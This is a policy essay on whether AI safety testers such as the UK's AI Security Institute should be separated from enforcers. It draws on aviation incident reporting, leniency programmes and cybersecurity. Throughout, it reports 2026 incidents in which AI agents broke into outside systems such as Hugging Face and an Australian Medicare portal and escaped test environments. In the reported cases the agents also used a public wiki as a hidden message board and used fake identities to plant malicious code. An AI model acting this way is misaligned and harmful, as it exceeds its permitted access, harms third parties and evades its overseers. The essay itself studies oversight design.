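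On 12 October, a day after The Telegraph reported the American reversal, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government had secured AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was still "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation.

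A British law that compelled access might not have prevented the problem, because it would be difficult to apply to Mythos 5.1, which nobody in Britain could buy or use. The law would work better for models that a company wants to sell in the UK, because the company would risk losing those sales. But if the US government objected, the company would have to disobey one government or give up the British market, at least for a while.

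Developers can also limit what they share. In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text. The company refused, saying the redacted parts could help its competitors. Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December that this justified withholding them from the public but not from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy. AISI may well see material that MPs do not, but it has no legal means of getting a document if a developer refuses.

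### From a finding to a body that can act

If AISI finds a serious problem and the developer does not fix it, three British regulators could in theory receive a referral. But each can act only on breaches of the laws it enforces.

If the agent in the invented case had copied customers' personal details from the other company's system, the Information Commissioner's Office could demand information, order changes and impose a fine. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers search engines and services where users share content with each other. It could act if a chatbot on such a service exposed users to illegal material. The Competition and Markets Authority, which handles competition and consumer protection, could pursue a company that misled customers about how safe its model was.

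AISI's main finding about Mythos Preview was that it can attack a company's network, and building such a model does not in itself breach data protection, online safety or consumer law. A statutory duty to refer findings would therefore achieve little unless Parliament also gave developers a legal duty covering such capabilities.

AISI's closest partners are security bodies. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that AISI would form a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI, and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. The joint team was to support a plan to ban AI tools designed to make child abuse images. Research can contribute to a binding rule this way, but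 the team's findings cannot have prompted the ban, because ministers had announced it before they announced the team.

The institute can also go directly to the prime minister. In a letter dated 29 November 2026, it told Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also warned that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, though it stressed its uncertainty. Burnham's office published the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) the next day.

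In response to the warning, Prime Minister Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He did not order developers to do anything, and it is unclear which existing law would have let him.

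The government has not ruled out new powers. Narayan (2026) told Byrne's committee in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The October Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. AISI could pass findings about escaped agents to this unit, but the unit would need its own legal powers to make a developer cooperate.

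American regulators have more encouragement to use test results. The AI Action Plan directed them to explore using evaluations when applying existing law, as Tom's Hardware notes. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might use a CAISI result to challenge a false claim about a model's safety. CAISI's parent department also controls exports of sensitive technology. But as in Britain, an agency would need to find a law the developer had broken, and a dangerous capability alone might not be enough.

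South Korea's law links testing to enforcement more directly. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the science ministry a legal basis for running an AI safety institute. The institute cannot issue orders itself, but the Act lets the ministry investigate companies and order them to correct breaches.

No finding by AISI or CAISI is publicly known to have led to a fine, a ban or another binding order against a developer. The most plausible exception is the US block on releasing Anthropic's models to foreign nationals, since CAISI tests capabilities that might worry officials enough to restrict a model, but Bloomberg's reports on the block do not mention a CAISI test. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic came from a dispute over weapons policy, not an evaluation. CAISI does some of its work in classified settings, so a finding could have influenced an official decision without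 the public learning of it.

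## Whether developers tell more to a body that cannot punish them

The main argument for keeping testers apart from enforcers concerns candor. A developer that fears a fine will keep quiet about its faults, so the government should give it someone to talk to who cannot fine it. The argument needs four premises:

1. Developers know things about their models that testers cannot find out alone.
2. Developers disclose less when someone can use the disclosure against them.
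3. A promise not to use information for punishment is easier to believe when testers and enforcers belong to separate bodies.
4. The information gained is worth more than the power the government gives up to get it.

All four have to be true. For example, if developers stay quiet mainly because of their competitors, a government that separates the two bodies gives up some power and learns little in return.

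### What only a developer can find out

AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company caught them and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When Hugging Face went public on 16 July, it did not know whose agents they were, because its own records of the attack were not enough to identify the source. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on 20 July, according to *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of that year's incidents.

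Outsiders can still find a good deal without a developer's help. Transluce, an independent laboratory, used records from a web-scanning service to show that agents had probed public data providers for weaknesses on three occasions in May and June. It tied two of these to OpenAI's agents by their targets, tactics and timing. In July, AISI tested agents with internet access and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including using fake identities to get malicious code into a real project.

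Tests like these show what a model tends to do. They can't show that it has already done it to a particular company, because the evidence for that is in the developer's logs. Often the developer doesn't know either until it searches them. OpenAI found one of the break-ins by its agents in a review of "billions" of runs, and Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of four incidents. A government that wants to know about such incidents therefore needs developers to search their logs and share what they find.

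### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a developer knows that its agent entered another company's system. If the developer tells the authorities, it gets technical help worth 1 but has a 50% chance of a penalty of 10. If it conceals the break-in, it has a 10% chance of being found out and losing 30. These numbers are illustrative.

Disclosure costs 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 on average, while concealment costs 0.1 × 30 = 3. The developer conceals.

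The government can change this decision in two ways. It can lower the chance of a penalty after disclosure to 10%, which cuts the cost of disclosure to zero. This is how separation is supposed to work. Or it can use compulsory testing to raise the chance of discovery to 20%, which doubles the cost of concealment to 6. Either change leads the developer to disclose. With the other numbers fixed, the developer discloses once the penalty risk falls below 40% or the discovery risk rises above about 13%.

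But a developer can also avoid searching its logs. Suppose it would then lose only 10 if someone else discovered the break-in, because it could truthfully say it hadn't known. The table compares the average loss from each choice when a break-in has occurred.

| Situation | Search and disclose | Search and conceal | Don't search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Penalty risk after disclosure cut to 10% | 0 | 3 | 1 |
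| Discovery risk raised to 20% | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Cutting the penalty risk now gets the developer to search and disclose. Raising the discovery risk to 20% does not have this effect, because a developer that stays ignorant loses only 2. The government would also have to punish developers for failing to search, with a loss of more than 20 in this example.

A developer might call that rule unfair unless the government also said how thorough a search has to be.

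Merging testers and enforcers into one body could change both risks. If the merged body raised the discovery risk to 20% but also raised the penalty risk after disclosure to 80%, the developer would expect to lose 7 by disclosing and 6 by concealing, so it would conceal again.

### Other reasons to keep quiet

In the model, punishment is the main risk of disclosure, but developers also have secrets to protect from competitors. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, warns that concern about intellectual property can lead to under-reporting and cites the difficulty of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Anthropic also cited intellectual property when it refused to show a House of Commons committee an unredacted report, even though the committee couldn't fine it. Separating testing from enforcement doesn't address this concern. Strict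 confidentiality might, but a body that enforces the rules can offer that too.

Developers also cooperate with bodies that can punish them. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) supervised ten large developers and got all of them to make or promise changes, including clearer privacy policies and better evidence that safeguards worked. *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm TLT, says the regulator worked partly from information the developers provided.

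These cases are weak evidence about hidden faults, though. Anyone can read a vague privacy policy, so a developer reveals little by discussing it. Fear of punishment probably matters more when the developer would be disclosing a break-in that nobody else has noticed.

The type of fault also matters in another way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting systems may work better for risks that companies share an interest in reporting, or when safe harbors protect those who report. OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw in a program called Artifactory to reach the internet, and OpenAI told the program's maker about it. That disclosure helped get the software fixed and did OpenAI little harm, while admitting that it had missed earlier warnings was much more damaging.

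### Whether a separate body makes the promise credible

An enforcer can promise leniency to developers who disclose violations even if it also does the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that audit themselves, disclose violations promptly and correct them, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. European aviation law similarly makes reporting compulsory and protects the person who reports.

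A separate institute that relies on voluntary access has its own reason to resist handing over developers' files, because it loses that access when developers stop trusting it. Officials in a merged body would be under more pressure to hand files over after a public scandal, and investigators can't forget an admission once they have heard it.

But separation alone doesn't keep information from enforcers. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the Hugging Face attack. Three of their researchers spent six days at the company, and METR took no payment from OpenAI. They published their findings on 26 August. Two weeks later, Senator Josh Hawley cited those findings when he opened an investigation into OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

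NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also expected to examine METR in its own investigation of AI companies. In Britain, the ICO said in October that it had made enquiries with AISI as well as with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nobody broke a promise in these cases. METR published its findings, and AISI's own tests had affected outsiders. Still, a developer deciding what to tell a tester would have reason to consider who might question that tester later.

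A national institute also can't make promises on behalf of other countries. AISI could keep a developer's admission from British regulators, but the FTC and the European Commission could still demand the same facts from the developer.

In the model, a developer needs more trust in the promise before disclosing when the penalty is larger. If the risk of a penalty is 10% when the promise holds and 50% when it fails, a developer facing a penalty of 10 discloses if it thinks the promise has more than a 25% chance of holding. If the penalty is 20 and nothing else changes, it must think the chance is more than 75%. A rule written into law therefore becomes more important as the possible fine grows.

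### What the information is worth

One developer's disclosure can help others find the same problem. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq (2026), a disclosure by OpenAI led Anthropic to review its own cyber tests, and Anthropic found that its models had got into three organisations' systems.

The Hugging Face attack also gives the strongest reason to doubt that getting more information is worth giving up the power to punish. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal OpenAI team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI had much of the information it needed and didn't act on it. If it had told AISI in May, the institute could have advised it to stop the tests but couldn't have forced it to.

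A government could promise not to fine a company for information it volunteers, but keep the power to halt a dangerous test. The American workplace-safety rule, with its exception for imminent dangers, works somewhat like this. The government could also still bring a case against the company based on evidence that investigators find elsewhere.

The government would still lose some deterrence, because a company that expects to escape a fine by confessing may spend less on preventing the fault. This matters more if developers can prevent such faults at reasonable cost. OpenAI probably could have prevented some of the harm, since it said its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

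### What developers disclosed in 2026

The table lists the main disclosures by developers whose agents entered outside systems or used them in unexpected ways.

| Developer and event | Disclosure | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, 10–12 July | Public statement, 21 July | Hugging Face had published its own account on 16 July |
| Anthropic: three break-ins during cyber tests | Public report, 30 July | A review that followed OpenAI's disclosure |
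| Anthropic: a fourth break-in | Public report, 9 September | A later review of transcripts |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal, 19 June | Email to the agency, 10 September | A review after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI: unexpected use of US government sites | Public statement, late September | Unclear |
| OpenAI: a New South Wales government system, around the end of September | Notice to the state government within 48 hours | Real-time monitoring, according to OpenAI |

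The Medicare case shows how long a break-in can stay hidden. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. It then waited another 29 days before emailing an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

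OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident much faster, going public one day after it made the connection. This fits the model, because Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to law enforcement, so the chance of discovery was high. In the Australian case, nobody seems to have suspected anything.

However, there are more innocent explanations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He also said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A company reviewing billions of runs might well need a few weeks to understand what it has found.

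The press revealed at least one incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI said it was developing a framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained when it learned about the wiki or why it had not disclosed it.

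Google and Meta are harder to assess. Lemieux and Abouzeid's record of incidents, which runs to the end of September, includes no disclosure by either company that its agents had entered an outside system. The companies may have had no such incidents, or they may not have found or reported them. Google's Gemini model appears in the record only for its behaviour in a simulation. The ICO asked Meta about the testing and use of agents but did not accuse it of a break-in.

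### The inquiries that followed

Voluntary disclosure did not satisfy investigators. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions and complained that it had redacted important details, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Some of the gaps came from limits OpenAI had set. It had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7–13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported, although OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. Senator Chris Van Hollen also asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to assess its models, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

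The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September. The investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said by then whether it had found any violation.

In August the ICO was only monitoring the incidents and had announced no formal investigation, according to LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*, but by October it was questioning the companies. Parliament also began to hear from people outside the companies' control. On 13 October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees testified to a House of Commons committee, which immediately put their evidence to current representatives of four developers, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry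 into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees who are willing to testify make discovery more likely without any new testing powers.

Scrutiny may have made OpenAI quicker to disclose breaches. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon credits real-time monitoring for the 48-hour notice to New South Wales. But OpenAI introduced its new measures after the earlier breaches, and by then the Australian prime minister had publicly criticised its delay. Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI would support compulsory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations". This suggests the problem was partly uncertainty about what to report, which a use restriction wouldn't fix.

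Developers also kept disclosing after 2 August, when the EU gained the power to fine them. This suggests that the risk of a fine doesn't always silence them, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI and Anthropic were already under investigation or close observation by then, and staying silent had become riskier.

This evidence can't settle whether developers tell more to a body without enforcement powers. Lemieux and Abouzeid stress that they could include only cases that someone had observed and disclosed, and that the number of runs in which nothing went wrong is known only for AISI's tests. The public also can't see what developers told AISI in private. A fair test would compare the incidents in a developer's logs, which only the developer could supply, with what it told an institute and what it told an enforcer.

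### Self-reporting in other industries

Research on older industries offers better evidence about leniency, but not about separate institutes. In the US, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape prosecution under a policy that the Justice Department expanded in 1993. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) estimated from twenty years of cartel cases that the policy raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the formation of new cartels by 59%. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so both figures depend on his mathematical model of how cartels form and collapse. Cartel members also have a reason to confess before their partners do, which a developer hiding its own agent's break-in lacks, though an employee or the victim might speak first.

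The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy is a closer match. It reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compared facilities that used the policy with others that did not. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures or if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both routes in the model therefore seem to increase disclosure, although regulators may have targeted facilities that had more to report.

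In both programmes, the body that offered leniency could also bring cases. This counts against the claim that a credible promise requires a separate organisation. Neither study compared a merged body with a separate one, so separation might still help.

Disclosure may also harm companies less than they expect. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's hospitals, which began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study compared one hospital system before and after the change, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

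A bigger worry is which violations companies choose to report. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy with those the agency found itself. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to involve paperwork than emissions. AI developers might likewise use a lenient channel to report a badly configured test but not an agent that had stolen credentials.

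## Aviation: safety reports kept away from enforcement

American aviation allows a rough comparison between an enforcer and a separate body, which the cartel and pollution studies did not. In 1976 the regulator handed its reporting programme for pilots and controllers to an agency that could not punish anyone.

### From a near miss to a reporting system

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots and notified the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but there was no accepted way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92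 people on board.

The FAA started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It offered to waive penalties for people who promptly reported safety incidents, but the programme produced very little. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that pilots and controllers did not trust the FAA. They believed it had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA had also withdrawn its promise of immunity about a year into a reporting scheme that ran from 1968 to 1971, and reports then fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme.

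The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA researched flight safety but had no power to fine a pilot or suspend a licence. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold, according to congressional testimony that Eisenbraun cites.

This is fairly good evidence that a separate body makes a promise of leniency easier to believe. The FAA had already offered a waiver in 1975, so the waiver alone can't explain the increase. But the FAA had also won over the main pilots' and controllers' organisations, partly by agreeing to keep airline names and aircraft makes out of the data, and those organisations encouraged their members to take part. The FAA's record was also unusually bad, and a regulator that had kept its earlier promise might not have needed NASA.

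### What happens to a report

Anyone who sees a hazard can file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. FAA advisory circular 00-46F, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), describes how NASA handles the form once it is filed.

NASA's staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They refer crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with the reporter's name still attached, and inform the FAA in both cases. For any other report, an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. Analysts delete the names of people and companies from the text, along with anything else that could identify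 them, and then destroy the original.

If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever could fix it, such as the FAA or an airport, but it cannot order a repair.

A regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using these reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except for crimes and accidents. Because the ban covers derived information, the FAA also can't use a report as a lead to find other evidence of what it describes.

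The circular offers a second protection, a waiver of penalties. The FAA will not fine a person or suspend their licence if:

1. the violation was inadvertent;
2. it did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that showed the person was unqualified or incompetent;
3. the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
4. the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

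The waiver removes the penalty but not the finding of a violation. Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above the assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA can investigate using radar records and the controller's account, and formally find that the pilot broke the rules. The pilot then produces the stamped strip and keeps flying. The finding rules out a second waiver for any mistake the pilot makes in the next five years.

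Reynard ran ASRS, so he had seen what reporters asked for. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, he thought the ban on using reports for enforcement was essential but that a reporting system might succeed without the waiver. The ban is also harder for the FAA to drop, because it is a regulation, while the waiver is in the circular, which states that it does not have the force of law.

### How much leniency reporters needed

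The original waiver was much broader. If anyone reported an incident on time, the FAA could not punish anybody involved in it. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed ending the waiver while keeping reports anonymous. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. He also complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

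Bond's critics disputed how much the protection had hindered enforcement. A congressman who examined the blocked cases found that about 28% had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed, a problem that a small administrative change could have fixed. The president of the pilots' union warned that nobody would describe an incident in detail if the FAA could then use the description to build a case. He had misunderstood the proposal, which would have kept the reports themselves from the FAA. But people deciding whether to report an incident could have made the same mistake, and the protection would then have done little to encourage them.

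The two sides compromised in July 1979. Since then the waiver has covered only the person who files a report, and only if the FAA has not recently found that person in violation. The FAA can finish its investigation and record what it finds.

Reporting grew after the change, whereas it had collapsed in the earlier scheme. ASRS was receiving a little over 5,000 reports a year before the compromise, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 in 2023. Air traffic also grew a lot over those decades and online forms made filing easier, so the narrower waiver may still have discouraged some reports. But the figures suggest that people will keep reporting to a body they trust even without complete immunity, which is encouraging for a government that wants both candor and enforcement.

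### Programmes that bring the regulator in

NASA removes airlines' names before the FAA or anyone else sees a report, which makes it harder to correct a problem at a particular airline. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees instead report to a programme at their own company, and a committee with one representative each from the FAA, the employer and the workforce reviews the reports. If the committee agrees to accept a report, the FAA generally takes no action against the reporter, and the committee decides what needs fixing. If it rejects the report, the reporter could face enforcement, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

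Under ASAP, people report their own mistakes even though an enforcer, the FAA, reads the reports. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counted 1,072 reports in six months from 292 participating members of its programme for charter operators. Reporters have some protection because the FAA can't reject a report on its own authority without the employer and the union knowing.

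Air traffic controllers have a similar programme. After ASRS began receiving copies of its reports in November 2009, controllers' share of ASRS reports rose from about 1% to about 10%, partly because of the added copies. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ASRS officials also found the controllers' reports more candid and detailed. Most American controllers work for the FAA, so the greater candor suggests that a good agreement with an enforcer can work at least as well as reporting to a separate body.

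Part 193 of the FAA's regulations addresses a different worry, that information given to the regulator will reach the press, competitors or people with lawsuits. If the FAA designates a voluntary programme as protected, it must generally refuse to release what people submit, even under freedom of information law. It can still release information to correct a safety problem or for a criminal investigation. AI developers who cite intellectual property as a reason for secrecy might value this protection more than a waiver.

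In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours. Under its "just culture" rule, front-line staff should not be punished for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence and deliberate violations remain punishable. The regulation also bars employers from penalising staff for what they report, with similar exceptions, whereas the American waiver limits only the FAA.

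The two systems also treat independent evidence differently. European governments generally must not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only because someone reported it. That protection does not apply if a controller also saw the mistake. In the United States, the pilot with the stamped strip would still escape the penalty. The American rule therefore gives people a reason to report mistakes that others have already witnessed, though such reports probably add less to what the authorities know.

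### What the reports are worth

By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. In one case Eisenbraun describes, a controller cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night down to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind from the area, so NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there. NASA also says that ASRS contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight.

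Nobody has measured how many accidents the system prevented. Reynard acknowledged that a prevented accident leaves nothing to document. Bond claimed in 1979 that the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified. He had an interest in playing down the system, as its managers had in praising it. A disinterested study would check how often ASRS alerted the FAA to a fault before the FAA's inspectors found it.

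The number of reports also doesn't measure how safe flying is. Reports to ASRS fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall isn't evidence that pilots became more careful. ACSF's monthly count fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and the foundation suggested that the cause might be the season, better safety or less willingness to report. To calculate a rate, analysts would need to know how many incidents happened, including those nobody reported.

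Reporters have their own motives too. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, legal advice from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that pilots often file to get the waiver. That gives them a reason to describe a violation as accidental, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the agency does not verify reports. Still, Reynard counted human errors in more than 70% of reports, and reporters often admitted that the errors were their own. Even a self-interested report can be useful if it describes a confusing runway sign or a badly worded clearance.

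Analysts read every report, but there are too many to give each one full treatment. FAA's *Business Rules* states that fewer than 20% enter the main database, so a pattern could be missing from it because analysts judged each instance too minor.

The system protects individuals better than it protects companies. A pilot who files a report gets a waiver from penalties, but the airline does not, and the FAA can still fine the airline using evidence from elsewhere. This works well for reporting errors by pilots and controllers, but it does much less to uncover faults that a manufacturer might hide. That limit matters because the FAA has relied heavily on Boeing to check its own aircraft.

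### An investigator that does not regulate

The NTSB, an independent federal agency, investigates accidents. Its chair, Homendy (2026), describes its job in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* as establishing the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the United States. The NTSB can demand evidence, but it cannot write safety rules or fine an airline. It makes recommendations, and the FAA decides whether to adopt them. Federal law also bars using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

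The NTSB's independence lets it investigate the regulator. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and had failed to review the data it had. Those data showed repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Local controllers had also raised concerns, but the FAA had not acted on their recommendations. If the FAA had investigated the crash itself, it would have had to reach the same conclusion about its own managers.

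The collision also exposes the weakness of this arrangement. An investigator without binding powers can embarrass a slow regulator but can't act in its place. Half a century after TWA 514, a lack of reports was no longer the problem, because the regulator had the warnings and people still died. The NTSB's final report made 50 recommendations, and six months later Homendy (2026) was still pressing for action on them in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*.

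### Copying the system for AI

Several researchers have proposed bringing parts of this system to AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to improve incident reporting under the EU AI Act by separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigation authorities. *Beyond Training* itself argues that operators, regulators and investigators need to be separate institutions, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators to politicise them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on licensing advanced AI, includes Kris Shrishak's article "How to Deal with an AI Near-Miss: Look to the Skies" in its reading list. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites ASRS as an example of confidential reporting that gives people a reason to come forward.

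*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that reporting could bring AI closer to aviation's safety culture, mainly by exposing developers to more scrutiny so that careless ones invest more in safety. ASRS relies on nearly the opposite mechanism. Pilots admit mistakes because nobody will scrutinise them personally. A single AI reporting system would struggle to do both, because a developer that expected scrutiny would have a lawyer help word its report.

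Aviation also distinguishes between near misses and accidents, and many of the AI incidents of 2026 were closer to accidents. When an agent breaks into another company's system, there is a victim and possibly a crime, and ASRS would pass on such a report with the reporter's name attached. An agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed is a better equivalent of a near miss. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists explicit coverage of near misses among its criteria for judging national reporting arrangements. Break-ins would need a body more like the NTSB, and Britain's planned National Agentic Security Unit might do some of that work.

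The biggest practical difference between aviation and AI is the number of possible reporters. NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots in February 2026 alone, so a report about a misheard clearance could have come from thousands of people. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If a report described an agent that escaped during a particular kind of cyber test, officials could probably guess the developer even after an analyst had removed the company's name. The developer could probably guess which engineer wrote the report, since only a small team might have known about the escape. To hide the source, the analyst might have to remove the details that make the report useful.

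A legal ban on using reports in enforcement would still work when anonymity fails, because 91.25 applies even if the FAA knows who wrote a report. But such a ban would hinder enforcement more in AI. The FAA can build a case against a pilot from radar records and witnesses, whereas the main evidence against an AI developer is usually in the developer's own logs. If the developer reported an escape and the regulator then demanded the logs, the developer could argue that everything in them was "derived from" its report. Unless a victim or former employee supplied separate evidence, one report might protect the developer from any case. A law for AI would probably have to protect the report itself but let investigators use the underlying logs.

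The 10-day limit seems easier to copy, and its wording would discourage developers from not searching their logs. The deadline runs from when a person knew or should have known, so a developer that could have found a break-in months earlier would lose the waiver even if it reported promptly once it looked. Someone would have to define a reasonable search. OpenAI waited 29 days in the Australian Medicare case, which would have missed the deadline under any definition.

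A reporting system for engineers might resemble ASRS more closely than one for companies would. An engineer could tell a neutral body about a containment failure without waiting for the employer's lawyers. But engineers have less reason than pilots to fear a regulator's penalty and more reason to fear losing their jobs, so they would need the protection against employers that the European regulation offers. They also couldn't explain the causes of an incident as well as pilots can. A pilot can tell an analyst why a clearance was confusing, which Reynard considered the great strength of asking the people involved. An engineer can supply logs of what an agent did and an interpretation of them, but testers would still have to work out the cause.

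Alerts should transfer best to AI, because one developer's failure can point to a weakness in software or test methods that other developers use. If OpenAI's early warning signs in May 2026 had led to an anonymous alert, Anthropic might have started searching its own logs two months earlier. The alert might have helped OpenAI less, since it already had the warning.

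## Cybersecurity: voluntary partners and mandatory incident reports

The United States is turning a cybersecurity agency that companies work with voluntarily into one that also collects mandatory incident reports. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps companies and public bodies defend their computer systems. It can give binding instructions to civilian federal agencies, but it has dealt with most private companies only as an adviser and, like AISI, has depended on their goodwill.

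### How the voluntary system worked

A hospital can ask CISA to scan its internet-facing systems for known weaknesses. The service is free, and CISA can't punish a hospital that ignores the findings. CISA also collects "threat indicators", which are technical clues to an attack, such as the address of a server the attackers use. If one bank sends in such an address, CISA can warn other banks to block it.

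A company that shares these clues might also disclose customers' personal details, or breach competition law by exchanging information with rivals. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed much of the legal risk. Its text, published by GovInfo, bars lawsuits against private companies for sharing clues in line with the Act. The law also exempts companies from antitrust liability, shields what they share from freedom of information requests and limits federal agencies to using it for cybersecurity, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025).

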